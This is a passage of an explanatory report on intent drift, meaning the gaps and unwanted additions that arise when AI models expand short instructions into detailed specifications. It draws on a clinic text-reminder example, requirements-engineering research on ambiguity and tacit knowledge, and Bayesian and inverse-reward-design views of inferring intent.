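# Intent drift when AI models expand short instructions into detailed specifications

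## What it means for a specification to drift from the intent behind an instruction

Intent drift occurs when an AI model expands a short instruction into a detailed specification and introduces differences from what the person wanted. People now give models a sentence or two and get back pages of detail, which then govern code, documents, images or the work of other AI agents. The short instruction never settles every detail, so the model has to supply the rest, and some of what it supplies differs from what the person meant.

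The literature uses the key terms loosely, so this report defines them. An *instruction* is the short text in which a person says what they want. *Intent* is what the person wants from the result, including whatever they did not write down. *Elaboration* is the step in which a model expands the instruction into a *specification*, a detailed statement in plain or formal language of what a result must do or be. A *default* is the choice the model makes when the instruction leaves a decision open. The result can depart from the intent at any step, but *intent drift* refers only to departures introduced during elaboration. It excludes cases where a person phrases the instruction badly or a coding agent builds something other than what the specification describes.

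### Where elaboration happens

Elaboration is easiest to see in software. In *spec-driven development*, a developer first gets a specification, usually from an AI agent, and agents then build from it. GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro are two of the better-known tools. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found specification files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories, almost all of them first committed in 2025 or later (a single app generator accounts for 13,749 of the repositories). Among the practitioners they interviewed, agents typically drafted the specifications, while people supplied the intent and reviewed the drafts.

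What counts as a "spec" varies by tool. In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Böckeler (2025) tried three spec-driven development tools and found no general definition. The closest was a comparison with the product requirements document, in which a product manager sets out what a product has to do. Models can draft these documents too. When Böckeler asked Kiro, one of the tools, to fix a small bug, it produced four "user stories" with a total of 16 acceptance criteria, and one story dealt with category formats that did not exist yet.

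Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, gives the usual argument for detailed specifications. A developer who types "Add photo sharing to my app" leaves file formats, permissions, size limits and storage open, so the model has to guess them. Piskala's remedy is to write out the details: JPEG or PNG up to 10MB, only the uploader can delete a photo, nothing wider than 1024 pixels. That works if the developer chose those numbers. But Spec Kit's specify command takes the short prompt as its input, so the model may well pick the 10MB limit too, and then the guess has only moved from the code into a document. A person can still spot "10MB" much more easily in a document than in code, and Piskala does want a human review after each phase, but the review only helps if the reviewer considers whether that limit is right.

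Some image generators work in a similar way. A language model rewrites the user's few words into a long description before the generator makes the picture. Models also write formal specifications in logic so that other software can prove a program meets them. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues for more of this because a machine can check a formal specification but not a page of Markdown. The model still has to elaborate the user's request, though. In Lahiri's example, the request is to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one person expects [1, 2, 3, 4], while another expects [1, 3, 4] because the 2 occurs twice and should be removed entirely. Both readings can be stated precisely in logic, and the model has to choose one before there is anything to prove.

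### The clinic's reminder

Suppose a clinic manager types one sentence to a model: "Text patients a reminder before their appointment." An *atomic requirement* is a single requirement that somebody can judge met or unmet on its own. Split up that way, what the manager has in mind comes to ten:

- R1. Every patient with a booked appointment gets a reminder by text.
- R2. The reminder arrives two working days ahead, so that the clinic can refill the slot if the patient cancels.
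- R3. It gives the date of the appointment.
- R4. It gives the start time.
- R5. It gives the street address.
- R6. It gives a phone number for cancelling or rebooking.
- R7. Nobody gets a reminder for a cancelled appointment.
- R8. Patients who have opted out of texts get none.
- R9. No text arrives between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m.
- R10. The text does not reveal the medical speciality.

The instruction itself covers little more than R1. If somebody asked, the manager would probably mention R2 to R9 fairly quickly. The manager would not think to mention R10, because everyone at the clinic takes it for granted. R10 is also the one that can do real harm if it is missed, because other people at home may read messages that appear on a phone's screen.

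The model returns fourteen clauses.

| Clause | The model's draft | Compared with the intent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system sends a text reminder to the phone number on file for every patient with a booked appointment. | Matches R1 |
| 2 | The system sends the reminder 24 hours before the appointment. | Unwanted: replaces R2 |
| 3 | The reminder gives the date. | Matches R3 |
| 4 | The reminder gives the start time. | Matches R4 |
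| 5 | The reminder gives the clinic's street address. | Matches R5 |
| 6 | The reminder gives a phone number for cancelling or rebooking. | Matches R6 |
| 7 | The system sends no reminder for a cancelled appointment. | Matches R7 |
| 8 | The system sends no reminder to a patient who has opted out. | Matches R8 |
| 9 | The system sends reminders at a reasonable time of day. | Unwanted as worded: loosens R9 |
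| 10 | If delivery fails, the system tries once more after 15 minutes. | Welcome addition |
| 11 | The system logs every reminder and its delivery status. | Welcome addition |
| 12 | If staff move an appointment, the system sends a new text with the new time. | Welcome addition |
| 13 | A patient with two appointments on one day gets a single text covering both. | Welcome addition |
| 14 | The reminder asks for a YES reply, and the system cancels the appointment if none arrives within 12 hours. | Unwanted addition |

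Seven clauses match the intent, four go beyond it in ways the manager would welcome, and three are unwanted. The draft is decent, and most people skimming it would approve it.

### Omission, addition, substitution, weakening

An *omission* is a wanted requirement that is missing from the specification, in this case R10. None of the fourteen clauses stops a developer from taking the department name from the booking record, so a text that begins "Your HIV clinic appointment" satisfies all of them. Omissions are hard to catch because the reader has no sentence to object to and must notice that something is missing.

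An *addition* is a requirement nobody requested. Additions are not always faults, and the manager would keep clauses 10 to 13. Clause 14 is the bad one, because a patient who never replies to texts would turn up to find the appointment gone. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004), a draft textbook chapter, has a useful test for a related problem. A problem description is biased towards one implementation if it contains things with no justification in the world where the system will operate. Requiring the programming language Java may look like needless technical detail, but it is justified if the customer only employs Java programmers. Similarly, some clinics need a log of delivered texts and others don't, so a reader can't tell from the wording of clause 11 alone whether it is justified.

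A *substitution* replaces one requirement with another. Clause 2 sets 24 hours where the manager wanted two working days. Twenty-four hours is a common choice for a reminder, so the clause reads naturally, but a patient who cancels at that point leaves the clinic a day to fill the slot. One could also count this as omitting R2 and adding a 24-hour rule, but treating it as one substitution seems better because the repair is to change one number.

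*Weakening* means stating a requirement so loosely that unwanted results satisfy it. Under clause 9, a patient with a 7:30 appointment may get the text at 7:30 the morning before, which a developer could call reasonable even though the manager's limit was 8. Specifications in formal languages can also be too weak. Lahiri describes one that GPT-4 wrote in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both inputs, and it ruled out repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but it never required every common element to be in the result, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Changing an "if" to an "if and only if" fixed the specification.

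Comparing the lists gives two measures. *Coverage* is the share of the intended atomic requirements that appear in the specification (seven of ten here). *Precision* is the share of the specification's requirements that the person intended (seven of fourteen, if the welcome additions don't count as intended).

### When the clauses are right and the world is different

Comparing lists line by line hides a problem in the very first row. R1 is about patients, and clause 1 is about phone numbers.

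Requirements engineering, the discipline that studies how people's needs become specifications, has a standard treatment of this gap. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, locates requirements in the environment, meaning the part of the world around the machine. A specification is then a restricted sort of requirement, one that gives a programmer enough to build the machine without knowing anything more about that world. In the same year Jackson and Pamela Zave set out how the pieces fit together in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". They call the requirements R, the specification S, and the domain knowledge K. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page, which takes its definitions from their paper, separates R from K by grammatical mood. Requirements express how the customer would like the world to be because of the machine. Domain knowledge describes how the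 world is anyway. The relation between them is

K, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows, by proof, from K and S together. Domain assumptions plus the specification must imply the requirements, and the specification alone almost never does.

Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, quotes the five conditions under which Zave and Jackson would consider the job finished. First, the customer has accepted every requirement in R, and R as a whole expresses everything the customer wants from the project. Second, someone has checked that the statements in K are true. Third, S places no constraints on the environment, mentions only actions and states that the machine shares with it, and does not refer to the future. Fourth, there is a proof that K and S yield R. Fifth, there is a proof that K and S are consistent, since in classical logic an inconsistent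 pair would "prove" any requirement.

In the clinic example, the argument for R1 is that the system sends a text to the number on file (clause 1), that number is the patient's own, and a text sent to a patient's phone reaches the patient, so the patient gets a reminder. The reasoning is valid, but the middle step makes an assumption about the clinic's records that is not always true. A sixteen-year-old's file may hold a parent's number, and someone who registered years ago may have given a partner's. For those patients, the software does exactly what clause 1 requires, but R1 still fails. The patient gets nothing, and somebody else learns that there is an appointment. Adding a clause to protect the speciality would not fix this. The clinic would have to confirm numbers when people book, or specify something different for shared phones.

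The same pattern occurs in the engineering of cars and aircraft. In a handbrake example from van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines*, a controller releases the brake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver wants to set off. Engine speed also rises when the air conditioning starts, so on a hot day the brake can release by itself. Easterbrook discusses an aircraft example from Jackson, in which reverse thrust should be available only when the plane is moving on the runway. Software can't detect that directly, so the specification relies on pulses from the turning wheels. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa flight touched down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw. The flight computer did not register the landing, the pilot could not engage reverse thrust, and the aircraft overran the runway, killing two people. Several factors contributed, but the specification assumed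 that a plane moving on a runway has turning wheels, which was false during this landing.

Such assumptions also depend on place. Easterbrook points out that a password system that works in an office may fail entirely in a care home where residents share passwords because they can't remember them. A model given only the manager's sentence has no information about this clinic's records. Any assumption it makes will be about clinics in general, and the fourteen clauses don't list it.

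### Verification, validation, and three other problems

*Verification* is checking that the result meets the specification, and *validation* is checking that the specification is what the person wanted. Easterbrook divides each into two checks. In verification, analysts check whether the program satisfies the specification, and whether the specification satisfies the stated requirements if the domain properties hold. In validation, they check whether they have found and understood all the relevant requirements, and all the relevant domain properties. If the specification is precise enough, a machine can in principle verify the result. Validation always involves someone's judgement of what is true and what people need, and competent people can disagree about it.

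Finding intent drift is therefore a validation problem, and passing tests provide little evidence about it. An agent could write tests for all fourteen clauses, pass every one, and still ship a system that cancels appointments and names the department. The terms used in newer tools can be misleading. Piskala's workflow ends in a phase called "validate", which checks whether the code meets the spec, but requirements engineering calls that verification.

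Code can also diverge from the specification. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish *implementation drift*, where the agent departs from the specification while writing the code, from *spec decay*, where the code changes later and the specification is not updated. In their example, a specification has sessions expire after 30 minutes. If the agent implements 60, that is implementation drift. If the team later changes the code to 60 but leaves the specification at 30, that is spec decay. Intent drift would occur if the developer had wanted 60 all along but the model wrote 30 into the specification, even if the code matched the specification exactly.

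A *change of intent* happens when the person changes their mind, as when the manager reads clause 14 and decides that asking for replies is a good idea after all. Some recent papers also call this "intent drift", including *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) and *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (2026). The latter counts a revision as drift only if the user withdraws or replaces an earlier commitment. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) distinguishes such shifts from instructions that misstate what the user wants in the first place. A model that faithfully expands a misstated instruction can still produce the wrong specification.

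### Why there is no complete standard to check against

The clinic example is unrealistic in one respect, because it lists R1 to R10, which nobody in a real clinic has written down. If the manager did write them down, the list would itself be a specification, and it too might leave something out.

Zave and Jackson's framework has this problem too. Zave credits it with determining exactly what it means to complete requirements engineering successfully, and *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications* (Gunter, Gunter and colleagues, 2000) is a later, condensed version. But the condition that R express "all the customer's desires" is checked informally, by asking a customer who has to think of everything. Lahiri, writing about formal proof, likewise says that the user is the only oracle for a specification's correctness. Easterbrook expects every specification to be imperfect and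 to miss some requirements, because it approximates a world that keeps changing. More analysis reduces the risk but never eliminates it, and past some point it costs more than it saves.

Researchers can still study drift by using stand-ins for intent, such as a set of tests with known right answers. Lahiri would call a specification sound if it accepts the right answers and complete to the extent that it rejects altered ones. However, a stand-in can have the same gap as the draft. If no test checks what the text reveals, a specification without R10 gets a perfect score.

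The remaining terms describe ways of checking with the person or against what the person wrote. *Elicitation* is the general term for finding out what people need, through interviews, questions, observation, prototypes and similar methods. A *clarification* is a question that a model asks the person before or during elaboration. *Traceability* is the ability to follow a requirement back to its origin and forward to whatever implements it. A reviewer tracing clause 14 would find no origin for it in the manager's sentence. *Back-translation* means restating the specification in plain language without seeing the instruction, so that someone can compare the restatement with the instruction. It would probably reveal the automatic cancellations, but it would not reveal R10, which is in neither text.

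## Ambiguity and unstated knowledge in requirements written by people

Requirements engineers have spent decades studying what goes wrong when people give each other short, incomplete descriptions. When researchers traced defects in real projects to their causes, they found that very few came from *ambiguity*, meaning text that a reader can interpret in more than one way. Considerably more came from unwritten requirements. Much of the field's work still concerns ambiguity, and the usual advice is to remove as much of it as possible.

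### Kinds of ambiguity

The kinds differ in where the second meaning comes from. Any of them could turn up in requirements for the clinic's reminder system.

| Kind | Where the second meaning comes from | Requirement | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | A word has several meanings | "When the patient replies, the system clears the appointment." | It approves the appointment, or it deletes it |
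| Syntactic | The grammar allows several structures | "The system texts new patients and carers." | All carers, or only new ones |
| Semantic | One structure has several logical meanings | "All doctors receive a list of cancellations." | One list for everybody, or a separate list for each doctor |
| Pragmatic | The meaning depends on context | "The system sends the reminder after staff confirm the booking. This must appear in the log." | "This" is the sending, the confirmation, or both |

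Authors classify ambiguity differently. Ribeiro (2016), in *The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents*, divides the grammatical kinds further and pays special attention to where writers put "only". "The system only texts patients on weekdays" probably means that it sends no texts at weekends, but strictly it means that the system does nothing else. Readers rarely notice the second meaning, so Ribeiro expects such ambiguities to survive review.

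A *vague* requirement has only one meaning, but its limits are unclear, as with "reasonable time of day" in clause 9 of the clinic draft. When information is missing, as with R10 (the text must not reveal the medical speciality), the reader has no words to interpret.

Researchers disagree about how much of this to call ambiguity. Ferrari, in slides about a 2003 handbook by Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, notes that some authors count only poor expression, while others also count missing information, because people leave out facts that seem self-evident. De Bruijn and Dekkers (2010), in *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements*, count vagueness, which was by far the most common type in their sample (58 of 102 requirements). A figure for "ambiguous requirements" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the definition used.

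### When readers disagree without noticing

Parsers find more ambiguity in requirements than people do. De Bruijn and Dekkers ran a Dutch parser on their 102 requirements, and it found more than one grammatical structure for 94 of them. The average was 33 structures per requirement, even with a cap of 50. Three professionals who read the same requirements separately agreed on a single reading for 36, gave two readings for 41 and three for the remaining 25.

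In 2006, Chantree, Nuseibeh, De Roeck and Willis distinguished *nocuous* ambiguity in requirements, which readers are likely to interpret differently, from *innocuous* ambiguity, which they all interpret the same way. They collected phrases containing "and" or "or" from real requirements documents and asked a group of people how they read each one. They classed a phrase as nocuous if the judgments split by more than a chosen threshold, and as innocuous if nearly everybody chose the same reading, even when the grammar allowed others. They then tried to predict the splits automatically, mostly from statistics about how words are distributed in ordinary text.

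On this view, ambiguity depends on a text's readers as well as its wording. For example, "new patients and carers" doesn't specify whether the carers are also new. This could be harmless at a clinic that registers carers only once, but harmful at one that registers them more than once.

Nocuous ambiguity goes unnoticed because each reader sees only one meaning and has no reason to ask about it. Requirements engineers call this *subconscious disambiguation*. Even when readers agree with each other, they may all differ from the writer, or agree only roughly. One requirement in the Dutch project asked for an "overview of old and new values with difference percentages". The three professionals all took this to mean the change expressed as a percentage, but the wording leaves open whether to divide by the old value or the new one. They also agreed on some vague computing terms that a panel of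 nurses might have disagreed about. De Bruijn and Dekkers attribute this agreement to the professionals' identical backgrounds in IT.

### What people know and do not say

A careful reader can find an ambiguity in the text, but *tacit knowledge* does not appear there. Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016), in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, define it as knowledge that a customer has but does not pass to the requirements analyst, for whatever reason. The clinic manager's R10 fits this definition.

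Researchers simulated 34 interviews to study how ambiguity and tacit knowledge interact. Seven software engineers and eleven specialists in fields such as art history, health care and agronomy brought ideas for software they might want, and one of the researchers played the analyst every time. The team extracted 232 fragments of speech that the analyst had found ambiguous. Some were ambiguous because of vague terms, plurals or unclear pronouns, but most were ambiguous because of context, especially what the analyst already knew or believed.

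Ferrari and colleagues describe understanding as two steps. The analyst interprets the words, then checks whether the interpretation fits everything gathered so far, including the other requirements, the reasons for them, facts about the field and a rough mental picture of the system. If either step fails, the analyst notices and can ask. For instance, an art historian mentioned attributing paintings by the "connoisseurship method", a term the analyst had never heard. But if a wrong interpretation happens to fit, the analyst carries on with it.

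When the analyst admitted to not understanding something, the customer's explanation often brought out knowledge they had not mentioned. Ambiguity is a defect in a finished document, but in an interview it can prompt the customer to say more. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The work is described in the paper as a vision paper rather than a rigorous study, and the analyst, who researched ambiguity, probably noticed more of it than most people would. The 232 also exclude misreadings that never came to light.

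### Two projects where ambiguity did little damage

The Dutch project, which de Bruijn and Dekkers call Project X, was a large data-processing system with 279 written requirements. It took over 40,000 hours, against an estimate of 10,000, and was cancelled in May 2009 after independent testers found more than 100 blocking issues. The contractor thought ambiguity had caused many of them, which was plausible because the three professionals disagreed about 66 of the 102 sampled requirements.

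De Bruijn and Dekkers read through the 109 most serious issues, picked out five that looked like cases of ambiguity, and added 35 at random. They blamed ambiguity only if four things held:

- The software satisfied the requirement on a valid reading.
- The testers rejected it because of a different valid reading.
- The testers weren't merely asking for a different design.
- Clearer wording would have prevented the dispute.

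One of the 40 issues passed. It concerned batch programs that had to finish "within a reasonable time frame", a phrase that is vague rather than open to two definite, conflicting readings. Improving the programs' performance took about 550 hours, or 2% of the overrun.

Of the other 39 issues, the contractor accepted 27 as incorrect implementation. Five concerned things for which no requirement existed, one was a request for a new feature, and six were features the testers had overlooked or problems that nobody could reproduce. But of the 13 "incorrect" implementations that were examined more closely, nine had no matching requirement. The contractor had thought the complaints reasonable and called them bugs without much discussion. So at least 14 of the 40 issues concerned something the requirements document didn't cover. Some of these were arguably comments on the design rather than omissions,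 but omissions still far outnumbered ambiguities.

Philippo, Heijstek and colleagues (2013) studied a successful project in *Requirement Ambiguity Not as Important as Expected*. According to Ribeiro, the project had 205 requirements and continual testing, and ambiguity had caused three of 100 randomly sampled defects. Philippo and colleagues estimated that all three were very cheap to repair.

Ribeiro objects that random samples can miss ambiguities that are rare but expensive. The objection is fair for the successful project. If one defect in a hundred were expensive, a random sample of 100 would miss all such defects about 37% of the time. The objection is weaker for the study of Project X, because the authors read all 109 serious issues before sampling.

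Ribeiro then searched three whole specifications for the kinds of ambiguity that people tend to overlook, and asked each project's chief requirements engineer about the ones most likely to do damage. There was about one such ambiguity for every 15 pages. None of those the engineers reviewed had caused expensive damage, apparently because everyone had settled on the same reading without noticing the alternative. Daniel Berry supervised this thesis, co-authored the paper on the successful project, and co-wrote the handbook that supplied the checklist for Project X, so a bias against taking ambiguity seriously seems unlikely to explain these results.

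### What practitioners complain about

NaPiRE, short for "Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering", is a series of international surveys about what goes wrong in practice. Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering*, report on the 2014/15 round, in which respondents from 228 companies in ten countries chose the five most critical problems from a list of 21. These came out on top:

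| Problem | Companies that chose it | Companies that called it a major cause of project failure |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 109 (48%) | 43 |
| Communication flaws between the team and the customer | 93 (41%) | 45 |
| Moving targets (changing goals, processes or requirements) | 76 (33%) | 39 |
| Underspecified requirements that are too abstract | 76 (33%) | 28 |
| Not enough time | 72 (32%) | 24 |

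Incomplete or hidden requirements was the only problem to rank in the top three for every combination of company size and development method compared. Results vary somewhat by country. *Supporting Defect Causal Analysis in Practice with Cross-Company Data* (2017) reports that incomplete requirements and underspecified requirements tied at 42% among the 74 Brazilian companies.

These results mostly agree with the defect studies. The list has no separate entry for ambiguous wording. The closest is underspecified requirements, which the questionnaire describes as too abstract and open to various interpretations, so it mixes ambiguity with vagueness and missing detail. "Terminological problems" was also on the list but did not reach the top ten. The surveys are weaker evidence about causes, though, because usually one invited person answered for a whole company from memory. Such opinions can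 be mistaken. On Project X, for example, the issue tracker did not support the contractor's firm opinion about what caused the trouble.

"Gold plating", building features that aren't in the requirements, also ranked outside the top ten. It is the human version of an unwanted addition. People may do it less because every extra feature takes work. If so, the low ranking is weak evidence about models, which can add a clause with almost no effort.

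### Does conversation explain it?

The natural explanation for these findings is that people resolve ambiguity by talking to each other. The contractor on Project X knew from the start that the requirements were unclear and spent 180 hours on workshops to clarify them with the customer. The developers, who could ask questions, had hardly any disputes over what a requirement meant, while the three professionals on the review panel, who knew nothing of the project, disagreed about roughly two thirds of the requirements. However, this wasn't a controlled comparison, and the panel's job was to look for differences.

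Conversation doesn't explain all of the evidence. The testers on Project X worked from the original document and had little contact with the developers, yet the two groups rarely disagreed about its meaning. Ribeiro's engineers can't have resolved their ambiguities by talking, because they hadn't noticed them. Shared background seems the better explanation in these cases, since people in the same trade tend to interpret a text the same way. Probably both mechanisms matter, with conversation resolving the ambiguities people notice and shared background resolving many of those they don't. No study here measured how much each contributes.

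Neither mechanism helps much with a requirement that nobody thinks about. Berry, Lucena and colleagues, in *Scope Determined (D) Versus Scope Determining (G) Requirements*, describe a Canadian company that acquired a product and wanted to rebuild it on another platform. The original developers had quit, and the project manager's entire specification was "Mimic this Webpage." The new team could look at the page whenever a question came up, so they went straight to coding. They delivered six months late, and testers logged 681 defects in the next three months. Of the first 100, 37 came from missing requirements and the rest from programming mistakes. The developers could have found the right behaviour on the page, but only if they had thought to look for it.

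Programmers at another company described in the same paper filled gaps by inventing requirements, often influenced by what made their work easier. They did this separately, so the requirements they invented conflicted.

Persistent checking with the customer can work much better. Lihua Ou, a master's student, wrote eleven versions of a user's manual for a drawing program before starting on the design, because the customer kept finding things to correct. The manual took nearly five months of a ten-month project instead of the planned two, but Ou still finished on time with only minor requirements left to discover. The customer, Berry, was also Ou's supervisor and knew from earlier prototypes what the program should do. Most customers are less certain and less available. One NaPiRE respondent complained, "Customers have no time to explain what they actually need".

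### A model working alone

A model that expands the manager's sentence without asking questions gets no clarification from a workshop or a colleague. Its broad general knowledge should cover part of what human teams share. A capable model is likely to pick the conventional reading of an ambiguous phrase, much as Ribeiro's engineers did, and it can list the other readings if asked.

A model can also find some missing requirements. Berry and colleagues separate requirements that the existing scope implies from those that would change the scope. A calculator that divides has to check for a zero denominator, even if nobody wrote that down, but adding exponentiation would change the calculator's scope. In the clinic draft, clause 7 (no reminders for cancelled appointments) is implied, and a model can infer it from the purpose of a reminder.

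R2 is harder because the two working days come from how this particular clinic refills its slots. A new employee would have the same trouble. At one small software company that Berry and colleagues discuss, mentors add detail to assignments before giving them to students on short placements, who haven't been there long enough to fill the gaps. Regular employees get the assignments without the added detail. A model with access to the clinic's schedules and policies would be closer to a regular employee, at least for information somebody had recorded. R10 might not be in any file, but a model could reasonably infer it from information about medical privacy in its training.

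More knowledge of the field may help less than one would hope. *Effect of Domain Knowledge on Elicitation Effectiveness* (2016) found that an analyst's knowledge of the field had only a small effect on how well elicitation went, while the person being interviewed had a large effect. The study was of human analysts, so the result applies to models only loosely. Knowledge can even remove a reason to ask a useful question. A model that knows what connoisseurship is has no need to ask the art historian about it, so it misses whatever else the explanation would have brought out. Checking whether a reading fits the instruction also reveals little, because a single sentence contains almost nothing that a wrong reading would contradict.

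De Bruijn and Dekkers had five of the ambiguous requirements rewritten according to the handbook's rules. The average length rose from 25 words to 46, and the panel now agreed on the meaning of four of the five. Nobody checked whether the new versions matched what the customer wanted. They suspect that the visibly poor quality of Project X's document helped by prompting people to ask questions, and that a document that seemed to be of high quality might have created "false confidence", but they left this for future research. A model's draft usually seems to be of high quality, and a detail such as "24 hours before the appointment" can be unambiguous without being what the user wanted.

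## How a model fills the gaps in a short instruction

The model, not anyone at the clinic, chose the 24 hours in clause 2. The draft needed a number, and 24 hours suits many clinics. The model infers what a person wants from the instruction and from what people who write such instructions usually want. That works for most people most of the time, but it tends to fail people with unusual needs. A long specification also contains many such choices, so few specifications are entirely right even when the error rate per choice is low.

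### The instruction as evidence

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, split the process into two parts:

P(result | instruction) = Σ P(result | intent) × P(intent | instruction)

The sum runs over everything the person might have meant. The second factor, inference, is the probability of each possible intent given the instruction. The first, execution, is the probability that the model would produce this result if that were the intent. Bayes' rule breaks inference down further:

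P(intent | instruction) ∝ P(instruction | intent) × P(intent)

The last term, the *prior*, is how common an intent is among people who might make the request. The term before it is how likely someone with that intent is to write these words. A language model doesn't explicitly work through these formulas, but they reasonably describe what it approximates.

Suppose that 70% of clinics want reminders to go out 24 hours ahead, 20% want two working days and 10% want a week. If all three kinds of manager are equally likely to type "Text patients a reminder before their appointment", the instruction gives no evidence about which timing they want. A model that always picks the most likely reading writes 24 hours and is right for 70% of clinics. Picking at random in proportion to the percentages would be right only 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), so always picking the most likely reading is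 better if every mistake counts the same. But it is wrong for the same 30% of clinics every time, so a manager who needs two working days will get 24 hours however often they retry the instruction.

Liu and colleagues call this falling back on the "average user". They argue that larger models won't fix it, because the needed information isn't in the text, and a better model only learns the average user more precisely. They cite earlier tests in which users revealed a task piece by piece. Stronger models scored higher, but every model's score dropped by a similar proportion compared with getting the full instruction at once.

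The argument is right about facts that appear nowhere, such as how this clinic refills its slots, but an instruction often comes with other evidence. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026), annotators reviewed coding sessions that began with an incomplete instruction. They judged that an agent could have used the state of the project, error messages, earlier results and similar evidence to infer 52.49% of the useful requirements that users added later. The true share is probably lower, because the annotators knew what users later asked for, which makes a requirement look more obvious. Still, a capable model with access to the right files could fill a good part of these gaps without asking.

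Models don't always use the evidence they have. *TREK* (2026), a trip-planning benchmark, describes each traveller to the agent and checks whether the bookings suit that person's unstated needs, such as a pet-friendly hotel for someone travelling with pets. The strongest agent made almost no mistakes of other kinds but still failed on implicit needs 54% of the time.

In other cases the model seems to have inferred the intent but not followed it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) studied messages in which people shared something, such as a short story, and wanted only acknowledgement. Researchers could read that intent perfectly from a Qwen model's internal activity, yet its default reply respected it only 65% of the time and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. A model might add unrequested clauses to a specification for a similar reason, because it tends to offer more rather than because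 it misread the instruction, but the paper did not test this.

### Inverse reward design

The idea that a specification is only evidence about intent predates today's language models. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) applied it to robots that maximise a *reward function*, a formula that scores their behaviour. A robot normally treats the formula as the definition of what its designer wants. The paper proposed that the robot should instead treat the formula as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

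In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She tests it on grass and dirt and writes a reward that works there. Later the robot encounters lava, which the reward doesn't mention, and drives straight through. But a reward that penalised lava would have produced exactly the same behaviour on the test terrain as one that ignored it. The designer's formula therefore carries no information about lava, and the robot should be unsure about it. The model of the designer is

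P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β E[w* · φ(ξ)])

w* stands for the weights of the reward the designer really wants, w̃ for the weights she wrote down, and M for the environment she had in mind. ξ is the path a robot following w̃ would take in M, and φ(ξ) lists the features of that path, such as how much grass it crosses. Under the formula, designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in M, as judged by the reward they really want, and β sets how reliably they do so. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for every possible w*. These probabilities remain spread over different weights for lava, so a robot that plans cautiously goes around it, as robots did in simulation.

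The clinic manager probably pictured an ordinary appointment and a patient reading their own phone. If so, the fact that the sentence doesn't mention the medical speciality is no evidence that the text message is allowed to reveal it. A cautious drafter would also consider how much harm each mistake could do, which the likeliest-reading rule doesn't take into account. Even if only one clinic in ten cared about hiding the speciality, leaving it out would make almost no difference to the other nine. The drafter therefore has a reason to include R10 even without being confident that the manager wants it.

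Caution can't settle the timing clause, which needs a number, because no number is safe for every clinic. Inverse reward design also needs a list of candidate rewards and a description of the environment the designer had in mind, and a model expanding one sentence has neither. The bigger practical difference is that inverse reward design keeps all the plausible readings, weighted by probability, while a specification usually records only one.

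### Twenty guesses at once

Suppose a specification settles 20 decisions that the instruction left open, and the model has a 95% chance of getting each one right. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. That chance would be 82% at 99% per decision, and 12% at 90%. For a 95% chance of getting all 20 right, the model would need to be about 99.7% reliable on each decision.

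The decisions a model makes for the same person are rarely independent. A clinic that is unusual in one way is more likely to be unusual in others. Suppose each specification involves 20 decisions, and the model gets 99% of them right for the 90% of users who are typical, but only 59% right for the other 10%. Overall, it gets 95% of decisions right, and the average specification has one mistake. If every decision were independent with the same 95% accuracy, 36% of specifications would be entirely right. Here 74% are, and the unusual users get about eight wrong decisions each.

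Correlation also changes what a reader should do after finding a mistake. If the decisions are independent, one wrong clause doesn't make the others more likely to be wrong. In the correlated case, one wrong clause means an 82% chance that the reader is in the unusual group, and the chance that any other given decision is wrong rises from 5% to 34%. A manager who spots the 24 hours has good reason to distrust the rest of the draft. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how strongly such errors cluster in real specifications.

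A model can also repeat the same error across attempts, so running it several times and comparing the answers may not reveal a guess. Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested this in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, using short programming problems that earlier researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They generated ten programs per problem and compared their outputs on the same inputs. With GPT-4.1-mini, all ten programs behaved identically and were wrong on 23% of the ambiguous problems, 32% of the incomplete ones and 50% of the contradictory ones, compared with 11% of the original problems.

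One of the original tasks asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes integers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept writing programs that returned the largest number, but the hidden tests required the largest integer. Because the programs agreed with each other, comparing them didn't reveal the second reading. Ten tries can also miss a reading that the model does sometimes produce. If it came up a quarter of the time, ten tries would miss it about 6% of the time. Richter and Papadakis calculate that it takes about 300 tries to be 95% sure of catching any reading that comes up at least 1% of the time. Some methods for choosing questions to ask the user depend on disagreement between programs, so they produce no question in these cases.

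The effect was much weaker on harder, competition-style problems. Models often settled on one wrong answer to these problems even when the description was complete, and removing information made almost no difference.

### Which unstated requirements models meet

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed measurements of gap-filling. They assembled 20 requirements for each of three tasks (explaining a piece of code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions). Some requirements came from prompts that developers had published, and GPT-4o proposed the others by brainstorming or by looking for faults in model outputs. The researchers kept a proposed requirement if at least one of three human annotators thought it important.

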